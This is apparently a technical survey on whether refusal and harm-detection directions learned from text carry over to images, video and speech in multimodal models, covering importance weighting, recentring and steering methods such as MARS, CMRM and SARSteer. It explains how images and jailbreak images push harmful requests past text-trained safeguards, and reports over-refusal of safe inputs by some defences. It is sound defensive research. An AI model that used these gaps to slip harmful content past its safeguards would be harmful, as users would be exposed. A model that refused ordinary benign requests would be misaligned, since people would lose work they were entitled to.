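$$v_w=\frac{\sum_{p\in H}w(x(p))\,x(p)}{\sum_{p\in H}w(x(p))}-\frac{\sum_{p\in B}w(x(p))\,x(p)}{\sum_{p\in B}w(x(p))}$$

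With equal weights, this is the ordinary text direction.

A weighted average lies among the points it averages. In the six-prompt example, the first entries of the harmful activations are 4, 5 and 6, so no set of weights can produce an average below 4. If every request moves by (−8, 6) when it arrives as a picture, the harmful pictures average (−3, 11), which no weighting of the text activations can produce. The same problem arises whenever a linear classifier can separate text from images perfectly, because every weighted average of text activations stays on the text side. In this example, the unweighted direction is already correct, so weighting could only make it worse.

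The identity holds only if activations indicate harm in the same way in both modalities and text activations occur wherever image activations do. To use it, the developer also needs a good estimate of the density ratio.

### When the same activation means different things

In Case A, images lower every score by 3. This breaks the assumption that text and images share a label rule, because a score of −1 almost certainly means that a prompt is harmless but that an image is harmful.

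Even unlimited prompts and the exact density ratio of the scores would not help the developer, because weighting changes how much the prompts at each score count but not what share of them are harmful. The threshold with the lowest weighted error would still be 0, and the detector would still catch only 16% of harmful images. The weighted error on text, which is supposed to estimate the error on images, would be about 4%, while the true error is 42%. The weighted estimate of the share of images that are harmful would be 9%, when half of them are.

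Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, found a similar pattern in four vision-language models. They compared 972 written requests with versions that combined text and an image. Two other models judged that at least 97% of the pairs had the same intent. Harmful prompts consistently fell on the refusal side of a boundary estimated from text, but most harmful requests with images fell on the safe side. In the two models with the strongest safeguards, refusals of harmful requests dropped from about 80% to below 50%. An activation on the safe side is therefore weaker evidence of harmlessness when the request includes an image. (*SafeSteer* (2026) also reports that requests with the harm in the image lie closer to the harmless cluster, but it relies on a t-SNE plot, a kind of plot that can distort distances.)

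The text boundary did carry over to images for a different label, refusal. When Zhang and colleagues pushed the activations of requests with images across it, the models refused even harmless requests. So activations may be linked to refusal in the same way across modalities, even where their link to harm differs. If so, weighted text data could help predict which images a model will refuse. But a safety detector also has to find the harmful images that the model would answer.

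Weighting on the full activation instead of the score might restore a shared rule, because the full activation also contains information about whether an image is present. But this makes overlap harder to achieve. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes the same tension in studies that compare treated and untreated people. Recording more about each person makes it more plausible that the comparison accounts for every relevant difference, but also makes comparable people harder to find. In the extreme case, the rule is shared only trivially, because no activation occurs in both modalities, and the text prompts provide no direct evidence about images.

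### How many prompts are left

Even when the two distributions overlap, a few prompts can carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures how much data remains:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals $n$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single prompt dominates. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, show that it is approximately $n/\rho$, where $\rho=\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$. For normal distributions with variance 1 and means $\delta$ apart, the weights are $w(x)=\exp(\delta x-\delta^2/2)$ and $\rho$ is $\exp(\delta^2)$, so

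$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

| Distance δ | What 1,000 prompts are worth | Prompts needed for an effective 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368 | 272 |
| 2 | 18 | 5,460 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 810,000 |

The effective size of an actual sample can't fall below 1. The formula can give 0.12 because the average of the squared weights depends mainly on activations about 6 standard deviations from the text average, and 1,000 prompts will almost certainly include none of these.

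Case A already has a shift of 3 along a single direction, and activations have thousands of entries whose small differences can add up. If text and images differ by 0.1 standard deviations in each of 4,096 independent entries, $\delta^2$ is 4,096 × 0.01, or about 41. The best classifier would then identify the modality correctly 52% of the time from one entry and 99.9% of the time from all of them. An effective sample of 100 would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ prompts.

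This criterion is strict. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that in fairly general settings the required sample size is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here the KL divergence is $\delta^2/2$, which gives about 90 prompts for $\delta=3$ and nearly 800 million for the 4,096 entries. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains why the two criteria differ. The strict one squares the weights, which lets rare, very large ones dominate, while the KL divergence averages their logarithms. Past the required size, the guaranteed error falls only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that error takes 16 times as many prompts.

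Entries of real activations are correlated, so the relevant distance is $\delta^2=\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the modality shift and $\Sigma$ the covariance. A shift of a given length does less damage along directions in which activations vary widely than along directions in which they hardly vary. D'Amour and colleagues derive a limit that doesn't assume normal distributions. If every weight lies between 1/9 and 9, no classifier given equal numbers of prompts and images can tell them apart more than 90% of the time. If the activations have 4,096 uncorrelated entries, the average of each entry can differ between prompts and images by only about 0.04 standard deviations. Strong correlations loosen the limit on the averages, but not the limit on accuracy. Hua and colleagues separated image tokens from caption tokens without error at the input to the language model, so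 there was no sign of overlap there.

Subtracting the modality shift first could restore much of the overlap. In CLIP-style encoders, *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* found that at least 94.4% of the squared distance between the average image and average caption embeddings lay along one direction. If removing that direction cut $\delta^2$ from 41 by the same proportion, 1,000 prompts would give an effective sample size of at least 100. But the subtraction would then remove most of the shift, and the weights would correct only the remainder.

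### Estimating the weights

The usual way to estimate a density ratio is to train a classifier to distinguish source from target. If both sets are the same size and the classifier gives an activation a probability $q$ of coming from an image, the activation's weight is $q/(1-q)$, so $q=0.75$ gives a weight of 3.

This method works worst when the modalities are easy to tell apart. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that the estimates are often severely inaccurate once the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The example with 4,096 entries has a divergence of 20.5 nats. At divergences this large, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate even when its estimate of the ratio is poor, so training does little to improve the estimate. In one test, fitting a single parameter to 10,000 samples still gave an estimate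 far from the correct value.

*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows noticeably inaccurate log-ratios even for a smaller gap, between two-dimensional normal distributions whose means differ by 3 in each coordinate (a divergence of 9 nats). If the two samples are perfectly separable, the coefficients of a logistic classifier grow without limit during training, so the estimated weights depend on when training stops or how heavily it penalises large coefficients.

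Rhodes and colleagues improve the estimates by creating a chain of intermediate datasets between source and target, estimating the ratio for each step, and multiplying the results. This does not increase the overlap between source and target. Lam, Li and Prusty (2020) point out in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* that when the distributions are far apart, most weights shrink towards zero and a few become huge, even if the exact formula is known. Guarantees for weighting often exclude this situation. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much earlier work assumes either that the weights have an upper limit or that their exact values are known.

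### Clipped and flattened weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen limit with the limit itself. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues prove in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) that kernel regression can converge faster with clipped weights than with exact ones if the limit is well chosen. Another option, described in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024), is to divide the target density by a mixture of the source and target densities. If the target makes up a tenth of the mixture, no weight can exceed 10.

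Flattening raises each weight to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At 0 every prompt counts equally, and at 1 the weights are unchanged. For the normal distributions above, the effective sample size becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,e^{-\gamma^2\delta^2}$$

but the weighted prompts are now centred only a fraction $\gamma$ of the way from text to images. With $\delta=3$ and $\gamma=0.5$, 1,000 prompts are worth 105 instead of 0.12, but the weighting covers only half the distance. For the 4,096 entries, keeping an effective 100 out of 1,000 prompts requires $\gamma$ of about 0.24, which leaves more than three quarters of the gap. Flattening mainly reduces noise by correcting less.

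The best exponent depends on the problem. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) fit a linear model at several exponents and average the results. The unweighted fit makes up most of the average when the model is correct. Lam and colleagues first fit a regression, then weight only its residuals, which are usually smaller than the original values, so extreme weights have less effect. All these methods assume that the label rule is shared, so none can fix Case A.

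### When weights are unnecessary

Even under true covariate shift, weighting may be pointless. If the model being fitted can express the true rule, the rule's parameters give the best predictions at every input, and so on average over any mix of inputs. Tian (2024) gives this argument for maximum likelihood in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides, and credits the original analysis to Shimodaira. In this case, weighting leaves the fitted model unchanged in large samples and adds noise in small ones.

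Weighting helps when the source covers the target and the model is misspecified, meaning that it can't express the true function. Suppose the true function is $y=x^2$, the source is spread evenly from 0 to 2, the target is spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the model is a straight line. The best line has a slope of 2 for the source and 3 for the target. Giving inputs below 1 a weight of 0 and the rest a weight of 2 recovers the slope of 3 but discards half the data. If the source stopped at 1, no weighting could recover that slope. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that weights also help flexible models that still can't express the true function.

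Under covariate shift, a difference of means would need importance weights where a correctly specified logistic regression can do without them. This is because the class averages depend on which prompts the developer collected, even if the odds of harm follow a logistic rule exactly.

Importance weights can also have no effect on the trained classifier. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) trained logistic regression and a small neural network on two-dimensional data that a line could separate. Both models ended at the line with the widest margin between the classes, whether the classes had equal weight or one had ten times the weight of the other. This matters for safety classifiers because, with 4,096 entries and a few hundred prompts, a linear classifier can separate almost any training set perfectly. A penalty on large coefficients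 restored part of the weights' effect in Vo's deep networks. Vo's test of covariate shift provides little evidence, since every method scored about 50% on a two-way choice.

### Weighting by content

No published study appears to weight text data to estimate a safety direction for images, video or speech. D'Incà and colleagues transfer a text direction to other modalities, but they use a plain difference of means. The calculations above suggest that weighting by activation would rarely have helped.

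Weighting by the content of requests is more promising, because text and images may cover the same subjects even when they occupy separate regions of activation space. Each harmful prompt is weighted by its harm category's share among harmful images divided by that category's share among harmful prompts. Suppose 80% of the harmful prompts concern hacking and 20% concern weapons, while the shares are reversed for images. Hacking prompts then get a weight of 0.25 and weapons prompts a weight of 4. A thousand harmful prompts still have an effective sample size of about 308, far more than when the weights have to correct for the difference between modalities.

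The correction can be large because directions differ by category, although Joad and colleagues found that directions for related kinds of refusal cluster together. If the hacking and weapons directions have equal length and a cosine of 0.5, the unweighted direction has a cosine of 0.79 with the direction for the images' mix of subjects. Content weights remove this mismatch, but not any change caused by the image itself. The correction should matter more for scoring than for steering, since different refusal directions had similar effects on refusal rates.

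Developers can weight length and phrasing in the same way, both to match the target and to make harmful and harmless prompts more alike. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that classifiers trained to spot malicious prompts rely heavily on trigger words and phrasing. In one series of tests, accuracy was above 99% on four sets of malicious prompts but only 18–37% on cleaned versions that controlled for such patterns. Weights can reduce these accidental differences only if both classes contain examples of each style. The developer has to write new prompts if every harmful prompt starts with "how to" and no harmless prompt does, or if a category of harm appears only in the images.

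The most similar published method weights image–text pairs for ordinary image recognition. In *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025) used the similarity between each training image and a phrase such as "A photo of food" to estimate how typical the image was of the target. They then trained a new CLIP model with more weight on typical images. At checkpoints partway through training, accuracy on a test of pet breeds was 2 to 8 percentage points higher than without weighting.

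Uchiyama and colleagues also had to flatten the weights heavily. The estimated ratio is proportional to $\exp(a\cdot\text{similarity})$, with $a$ close to 100 in the original model, so an image with a similarity of 0.3 would count 22,000 times as much as one with 0.2. They reduced $a$ to 10 to avoid numerical overflow, which lowers the factor to 2.7 and is equivalent to flattening with $\gamma=0.1$.

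A developer who has images from the target can match content more directly by writing a text version of each one, as ShiftDC does with captions. Every image-text pair then gets equal weight.

### Correcting for a different share of harmful inputs

Harmful requests may make up half of a developer's prompts but only 1% of the images that users send. This is label shift, or target shift, where the share of each class changes but the distribution of activations within each class stays the same. A difference of means needs no correction because it averages each class separately, but the best threshold changes.

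For the text scores centred on +2 and −2, the threshold with the fewest errors moves from 0 to 1.15 when 1% of inputs are harmful. Among 10,000 inputs, 100 of them harmful, a threshold of 0 catches 98 harmful inputs and flags about 225 harmless ones. A threshold of 1.15 catches 80 harmful inputs and flags 8 harmless ones. Which threshold is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful request than to block a harmless one.

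The developer can estimate the share of harmful inputs without labelling any images. Kimura and Hino describe a method called Black Box Shift Estimation, which uses a detector's error rates on the source to interpret how often it flags inputs from the target. With two classes, the estimated share $\pi$ is

$$\pi=\frac{f-b}{h-b}$$

where $f$ is the share of target inputs flagged, and $h$ and $b$ are the shares of harmful and harmless prompts flagged on text. Here $h$ is 0.977 and $b$ is 0.023, so if the detector flags 3.2% of the target inputs, about 1% of them are harmful.

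In Case A, however, this correction makes the detector worse. Half the images are harmful, but the detector flags only 7.9% of all images because their scores have fallen. The formula then estimates that 6% are harmful, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.69. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.69 cuts the proportion of harmful images caught from 16% to less than 5%. The right correction would have been to lower the threshold to −3.

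## Recentring: removing the modality shift before using a text direction

In recentring, the developer estimates the average change in activations that an image causes, subtracts it from every image activation, and applies the text direction to the result. Unlike importance weighting, which needs text prompts that resemble the images, recentring doesn't require the modalities to overlap. It also needs far fewer examples, because it estimates an average rather than a density ratio. But it assumes that an image shifts activations by the same vector for every request.

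### How similar the shifts must be

Let $m$ be the estimated modality shift. The recentred activation is $x-m$, and its score is

$$(x-m)\cdot\hat r = x\cdot\hat r - m\cdot\hat r$$

Recentring changes every score by the same amount, so for scoring it is equivalent to moving the threshold by $m\cdot\hat r$. It can therefore fix Case A but not Case B.

In the six-prompt example, the mean scores on text are 7 and 2, and the threshold is 4.5. Suppose images change harmful scores by $a$ and harmless scores by $b$ on average, and the developer subtracts $c$. The means end up at $7+a-c$ and $2+b-c$, which are on the correct sides of the threshold if

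$$b-2.5 < c < a+2.5$$

Some value of $c$ satisfies this whenever $b-a$ is less than 5, the gap between the classes on text, so the two shifts don't have to be equal. But the further harmful scores fall relative to harmless ones, the more accurate the estimate has to be. If images lower harmful scores by 4 and harmless scores by 1, $c$ has to lie between −3.5 and −1.5. A developer who estimates the shift from harmless images gets −1, which is outside that range, so the average harmful image scores 4 and is classified as harmless.

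This mistake is easy to make because the images developers have are harmless. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, the paper that introduced ShiftDC, classifiers trained on text caught about 30% of harmful inputs that included images. If we again assume normally distributed scores with equal spread, subtracting the shift of the harmless inputs would raise this to only about 44%.

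Computing a score from the recentred activation doesn't change the model's processing, but putting that activation back into the model can change what later layers do, as in the ReGap experiments.

### CMRM and VLM-Guard

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, put the corrected activation back into the model. Their method, CMRM, compares a written request on its own with the same request plus a meaningless image. Let $x_{\text{text}}$ and $x_{\text{blank}}$ be the activations for these two inputs, and $x_{\text{img}}$ the activation for the request with its real image. The corrected activation is

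$$\hat x = x_{\text{img}} + \alpha\,(x_{\text{text}}-x_{\text{blank}})$$

One test set, VLSafe, pairs harmful written requests with harmless pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of the requests with the picture and 1.9% without it. CMRM reduced the rate with pictures to 3.2% when it used a separate shift vector for each request, and to 5.4% when it used one vector for the whole dataset. The result with the shared vector suggests that the pictures affected most of these requests in a similar way. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by about 2 points with the request-specific vectors and by up to about 2 points with the shared vector.

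Part of the recovery follows from the formula. If the real image is blank and $\alpha$ is 1, the corrected activation is exactly the text-only one. Both safety test sets contain only harmful requests, so the results don't show whether harmless requests moved by the same amount.

*VLM-Guard* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had the same aim but used projection instead of recentring. The method estimates safety directions from pairs of harmful and harmless written questions and removes the corresponding component from the activations. It then pushes inputs that score above zero further towards refusal. LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate fell from 34% to 6% with a blank image attached and from 15% to 4% on text alone, so some of the gain comes from stronger refusal in general. The method doesn't subtract the image's effect before comparing the score with zero, so a large enough shift could make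 it miss harmful requests.

In their audit of five models, Yin and colleagues compared subtracting the average image shift with other defences. Subtracting the shift raised refusals by 22 points on average, compared with 27 for instructing the model to ignore the image. Subtraction had smaller side effects, changing accuracy on a multiple-choice test of visual ability by no more than the measurement noise of about 2 points in every model family, while the instruction lowered Pixtral-12B's accuracy by about 4 points. (Yin and colleagues use the label "CMRM-like" for a text refusal direction, although CMRM itself subtracts an image shift.)

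Estimating the shift took only 50 to 97 requests paired with ordinary images. But at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, jailbreak images moved activations further than ordinary images did, in nearly the same direction. A correction based on ordinary images therefore removes only part of the shift caused by jailbreak images, where correction is most needed.

### How MARS works

D'Incà and colleagues designed MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering) to work without harmful images. It combines a text direction with recentring and steers only the inputs that look unsafe after recentring.

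MARS starts with 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary instructions, and keeps only the harmful prompts that the model refuses and the ordinary instructions that it answers. It then computes a refusal direction for each layer as the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last prompt token.

The model then processes 128 plain images in random colours. These have no meaningful content, so their average activation, $\mu$, should capture what images have in common. MARS subtracts $\mu$ from the activation of each new input. Using eight coloured images instead of 128 barely changed refusal rates in four of the five models tested, but lowered Molmo2's refusal rate for unsafe images by about 4 points.

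**Gate.** The recentred score decides whether to steer:

$$s=\max\big(0,\;(x-\mu)\cdot\hat r\big)$$

If $s$ is zero, MARS leaves the input unchanged. The threshold is so the average score of a plain coloured image, rather than the score that separates harmful from harmless text, and MARS pushes any picture that scores higher towards refusal. This works only if ordinary photographs usually score lower than plain colours and dangerous ones usually score higher.

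**Step size.** MARS measures the distance $\rho$ from the recentred activation to the nearer of two text averages, one for refused prompts and one for answered prompts. It sets the steering strength to $\rho/s$ (plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero) and multiplies this by $s\,\hat r$. The score cancels, leaving

$$x' = x+\rho\,\hat r$$

The gate is therefore effectively a switch, and an image that scores just above a plain-coloured image receives a full step. In their preliminary experiments, D'Incà and colleagues used a step proportional to the score.

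They call the sphere of radius $\rho$ a trust region because it keeps the steered activation close to activations from text the model has already processed. However, $\rho$ also includes distance perpendicular to the refusal direction. Suppose an image has a recentred score of 1, the average for refused prompts is 6, and the two are 12 apart in other directions. The distance between them is $\sqrt{5^2+12^2}=13$, and a step of that length along the refusal direction raises the image's score to 14, well past the refused prompts' average. If recentring removes too little of the modality shift, the remainder can make the steps longer.

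MARS adds the step to the original activation, not the recentred one. It therefore leaves the modality shift in the model and subtracts it only to decide whether and how far to steer. It steers all positions in the prompt at a single layer, and during generation it steers only the first new token.

MARS chooses the layer using three measurements on text: how closely the direction matches one estimated from a second set of prompts, how accurately the class averages classify these new prompts, and how far harmless prompts fall on the correct side of the midpoint. It rescales the measurements to a common range, adds them, and picks the layer with the highest total, which was between 22 and 26 in the five models. None of the measurements tests whether the direction separates images. Still, leaving out classification accuracy on text changed the layer in Molmo2 and reduced refusals of unsafe images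 from 68.1% to 12.3%.

### Results on images

D'Incà and colleagues tested MARS on ViSU, a collection of about 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images, by asking each model for a caption. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list.

| Model | Unsafe images refused, no steering | Unsafe, MARS | Unsafe, MARS without recentring | Safe, MARS | Safe, MARS without recentring |
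|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 26.4% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 97.1% | 7.3% | 99.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 72.8% | 10.3% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 2.2% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 66.4% | 0.6% | 5.3% |

MARS raised refusals of unsafe images by 25 to 68 points. Refusals of safe images were at most 0.5% without steering and reached 10% in the worst case with MARS. AdaSteer, an earlier method that adjusts steering strength using text alone, raised refusals of unsafe images by less than 5 points in every model.

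The Molmo2 result shows most clearly why recentring is necessary. Without it, the model refused 99.2% of safe images, slightly more than the 97.1% of unsafe ones. If nearly every image scores above zero, the gate opens for nearly all of them, and safe images are refused even when the direction ranks them correctly.

In Qwen3-VL, recentring worked much like a stricter threshold, since it reduced refusals of both safe and unsafe images. If we assume that the model refuses when a normally distributed score exceeds a cutoff, the average scores of safe and unsafe images are about 3.1 standard deviations apart without recentring and 2.8 with it, so the model separates them about equally well. Recentring increased this distance in the other four models. That is consistent with the algebra, because refusals depend on the gate, the push and the later layers as well as the ranking of scores at one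 layer.

D'Incà and colleagues also report that recentring improves separation, which they measure as the average cosine between unsafe images and the refusal direction minus the average cosine for safe images. This measure can increase even when the gap between the scores stays the same. Suppose an unsafe image scores 13, a safe one scores 8, and both activations have length 100. Their cosines are 0.13 and 0.08. If recentring lowers both scores by 10 and shortens both activations to length 10, the cosines become 0.3 and −0.2. The difference between the cosines grows from 0.05 to 0.5, but the scores are still 5 apart.

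None of the reported ablations replaces the text direction with a random one of the same length. In the audit by Yin and colleagues, random vectors barely changed the overall refusal rate, but that rate can hide changes in individual responses. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studies refusals when an image doesn't contain enough information to answer a question. Steering with a random direction lowered its refusal rate by only 0.8 points across 900 cases, but about 9% of responses switched between answering and refusing.

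#### Neutral wording with harmful pictures

Because captioning an unsafe picture is not always harmful, D'Incà and colleagues also used HADES, pairing its harmful pictures with neutral written requests. Unsteered models refused 17% to 65% of these, compared with 77% to 97% when the wording was openly harmful. MARS raised refusals of the neutral requests to 59% in Gemma 3 and to between 88% and 99.5% in the other four models, so in most of the models steering made up for the missing harmful words. On MM-SafetyBench, the gains ranged from 9 points in Gemma 3 to 42 in Molmo2.

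These sets contain only harmful requests, so they can't reveal over-refusal. The phrase list may also overstate the gains. InternVL 3.5 refused 88.3% of the HADES requests by this measure, but Llama Guard, the moderation model, classified only 79.8% of its responses as safe. At least 8.5% of responses therefore contained a refusal phrase but were classified as unsafe. Llama Guard received only text, with the openly harmful request in place of the picture, so it may have misclassified some responses.

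### Video and general ability

The same text directions also worked on video, though better in some models than in others. Video-SafetyBench has 2,264 pairs of harmful videos and harmless-sounding requests.

| Model | Refused without steering | Refused with MARS |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 8B | 28.8% | 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26.2% | 78.2% |

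D'Incà and colleagues stress that refusals in InternVL 3.5 rose by a factor of 2.5, similar to the other models. But the steered model still failed to refuse 88% of the requests. Its direction worked well on photographs, so the problem is probably specific to video. The average activation for plain still images may poorly estimate how a video shifts the activations, which would leave many harmful videos below the gate. Testing this would require recentring with plain-coloured videos.

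SASA, a defence trained on multimodal safety data, scored 76.9% on the same videos with InternVL 3.5, so the model can refuse them. But SASA often refuses safe inputs as well. With Gemma 3, it refused 71.1% of the safe ViSU images. The video results for MARS, too, include only harmful cases, so they don't show how often MARS would block an ordinary video.

The most serious side effect was in Qwen3.5. Its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU, a test of questions about images in many academic subjects, and from 35.6% to 24.5% on the harder MMMU-Pro. The MMMU drop is large, about a quarter of the model's correct answers, though D'Incà and colleagues describe the Qwen3.5 result as modest over-refusal. The other four models lost no accuracy on either test.

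The captioning test did not reveal this loss, since steered Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of safe images there. Recentring made little difference to the loss, as accuracy on MMMU-Pro was 25.8% without recentring. An exam question with a diagram may start from a different baseline than a request to caption a photograph, so a gate that works for one could open too often for the other. A developer therefore has to test the method on the kinds of harmless requests that users send, rather than rely on a low over-refusal rate for one kind.

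### Do images make a request look safer or more dangerous?

The ShiftDC experiments showed that images make requests look safer to the model. D'Incà and colleagues found that images lean towards refusal whether or not they are safe. The two studies use different reference points, which is why their findings seem to contradict each other.

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* compares requests shown as images with captioned ones and with the text boundary. D'Incà and colleagues measure the cosine between the image activation and the refusal direction. A positive cosine shows that the score is above zero, but not whether it is higher or lower than it would have been for text.

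Image scores can therefore lean towards refusal even when images make requests look safer to the same model. In the six-prompt example, even the harmless prompts have positive scores, averaging 2. Suppose images lower the average harmful score from 7 to 4 and the average harmless score from 2 to 1. Both image averages are still above zero, so they lean towards refusal. But they are also lower than on text and below the threshold of 4.5, so the requests look safer.

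The requests also differ. The ShiftDC experiments used harmful and harmless questions about pictures, while D'Incà and colleagues asked for captions. Captioning requests differ in both task and modality from the text prompts used to find the refusal direction, so some of the positive score could come from the task.

Still, the choice of reference point probably doesn't explain everything, because images affect refusals differently in different models even when the comparison is the same. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a blank image to written requests and left the text unchanged. This raised refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects by 28 to 32 points in Qwen3-VL-8B (across three runs), 51 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, 34 in GPT-4o mini and 23 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The blank image had no statistically clear effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B or InternVL3-8B.

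Two other open models became less safe. Pixtral-12B answered 81% of harmful requests, up from 48%, and safety in LLaVA-1.5-7B weakened by 39 points. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a real difference between models in whether the effect is positive or negative, not as a conflict with the ShiftDC experiments.

Both explanations probably apply. In LLaVA-1.5, images probably move requests away from refusal, as the ShiftDC experiments found. In Qwen3-VL, they probably move requests towards it, so the positive scores there may reflect a real shift as well as the choice of zero as the reference. The evidence for a shift towards refusal is weaker for Gemma 3, where a blank image raised refusals by only 7 points in a larger version of the model, and for InternVL 3.5, which the blank-image experiments didn't include. All of this is inference, since Zhang and colleagues measured behaviour, not activations.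 A direct test would compare scores along a text direction for matched requests with and without images, in both older and newer models.

Recentring subtracts the measured shift, so it offsets the effect of images whether they raised or lowered the scores. The sign of the shift therefore matters less than it does for a method that always pushes in one direction. MARS also increased refusals in LLaVA-1.5-13B, by 32 points on HADES and 28 on unsafe ViSU images, even though the model had refused only 33 of the 100 harmful prompts used to estimate the direction.

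The blank-image results also give mixed evidence on whether the shift is the same for all requests. In Qwen3-VL, the blank image raised refusals of plainly neutral requests by only 3 points, compared with 29 for sensitive ones. A common shift would have this effect, because only requests already close to the refusal threshold would cross it. But when Zhang and colleagues added a blank image to harmful requests disguised in four different ways, attack success fell for three of the disguises and rose by 10 points for the fourth, an increase of borderline statistical significance. If the increase is real, a single correction would not suit all four disguises.

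Even blank images can affect refusals differently. In Qwen3-VL, refusals were 16 points higher with a large white image than with a small one. Adding a similar number of filler text tokens didn't raise refusals above the level without an image, so the length of the input wasn't the cause. In Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refusals were 22 points higher with black images than with white ones. Using random colours, as MARS does, averages out the effect of colour, but developers should also match the size of the neutral images to those that users send.

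### A shared direction and a shrinking signal

If images reduce the difference between harmful and harmless requests, recentring can't restore it. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) reports this problem in omni-modal models, which handle several kinds of input. The researchers built AdvBench-Omni, a dataset designed to separate a request's meaning from its modality. They found that the refusal vector shrinks in the middle layers, an effect they call mid-layer dissolution, but the modalities still share a refusal direction.

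Their method, OmniSteer, extracts this shared direction by singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions that account for most of a set of vectors. Small added networks called adapters then set the steering strength for each input. OmniSteer raised the refusal rate on harmful inputs from 69.9% to 91.2% while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

A shared direction can help when the harmful–harmless contrast is rotated in images. In the earlier example of rotation, scaling the text and image directions to length 1 and applying SVD gives a main direction halfway between them. Its cosine with each is 0.92, compared with 0.71 between the two. Recentring would leave the text direction unchanged. Without the scaling, modalities in which the refusal vector has shrunk would have less influence on the shared direction.

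Adjusting the strength addresses the shrinkage itself. Take the earlier case in which images reduce the mean scores from 7 and 2 to 3 and 2. Recentring can move these to 5 and 4, on either side of the threshold, but they are still only 1 apart. Restoring the original gap requires stretching the scores around their midpoint:

$$s' = 4.5 + 5\,(s-2.5)$$

This gives 7 and 2 again. Stretching also multiplies the spread within each class by 5, so it doesn't improve AUROC at that layer. It restores the performance the detector had on text only if the spread had shrunk as much as the gap. Stretching may still bring back refusals if later layers respond only to a strong signal.

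MARS can already compensate for some of the shrinkage because its step size doesn't depend on the size of the score, so a harmful image that barely passes the gate still gets the full step. But when the gap is small compared with the spread, many harmful images score below the gate and many harmless ones score above it. An adapter that reads the whole activation could do better by using signs of harm that lie outside the refusal direction. This could matter especially for images, since Li and colleagues needed at least 50 directions to capture the difference between safe and unsafe ones.

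However, OmniSteer needs harmful examples in each modality to extract a shared direction, and its adapters need training, so it loses much of the appeal of a text direction. Its overall rise to 91.2% also comes from combining the new direction with adaptive strength, so the result doesn't show how much each contributes. A developer with no harmful images can still use recentring, but would need a labelled test set to tell whether the contrast has shrunk too much for recentring to work.

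## Speech: where text directions transfer and audio directions fail

A spoken request should be an easier target for a text direction than a photograph, because it has an exact written equivalent. Foo and Lee found that a direction estimated from text had almost the same effect in an audio model as one estimated from speech. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering methods developed for text models fail on audio. But Lin and colleagues used recordings to compute the vectors that failed, so their result isn't a failure of transfer from text to audio and mostly doesn't conflict with Foo and Lee's.

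### Steering with vectors computed from speech

Lin and colleagues used a speech synthesiser to read out harmful questions. They paired each with a harmless question in similar words, such as how to get an official bank statement instead of a fake one. They computed two vectors at each layer from 100 pairs. The harmful-to-safe vector is the average activation for harmless recordings minus the average for harmful ones. The compliance-to-refusal vector is the average activation for harmful recordings the model refused minus the average for harmful recordings it answered.

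They added each vector, scaled by 0.1, while the models generated replies. The table gives attack success rates on 250 other harmful recordings, as judged by a separate language model. The last column is for SARSteer, the method they propose instead.

| Model | No steering | Harmful-to-safe | Compliance-to-refusal | SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 84.0% | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 72.4% | 30.7% | 10.0% |
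| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 42.0% | 58.8% | 52.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 7.2% | 62.8% | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 34.0% | 50.8% | 26.8% | 30.0% |

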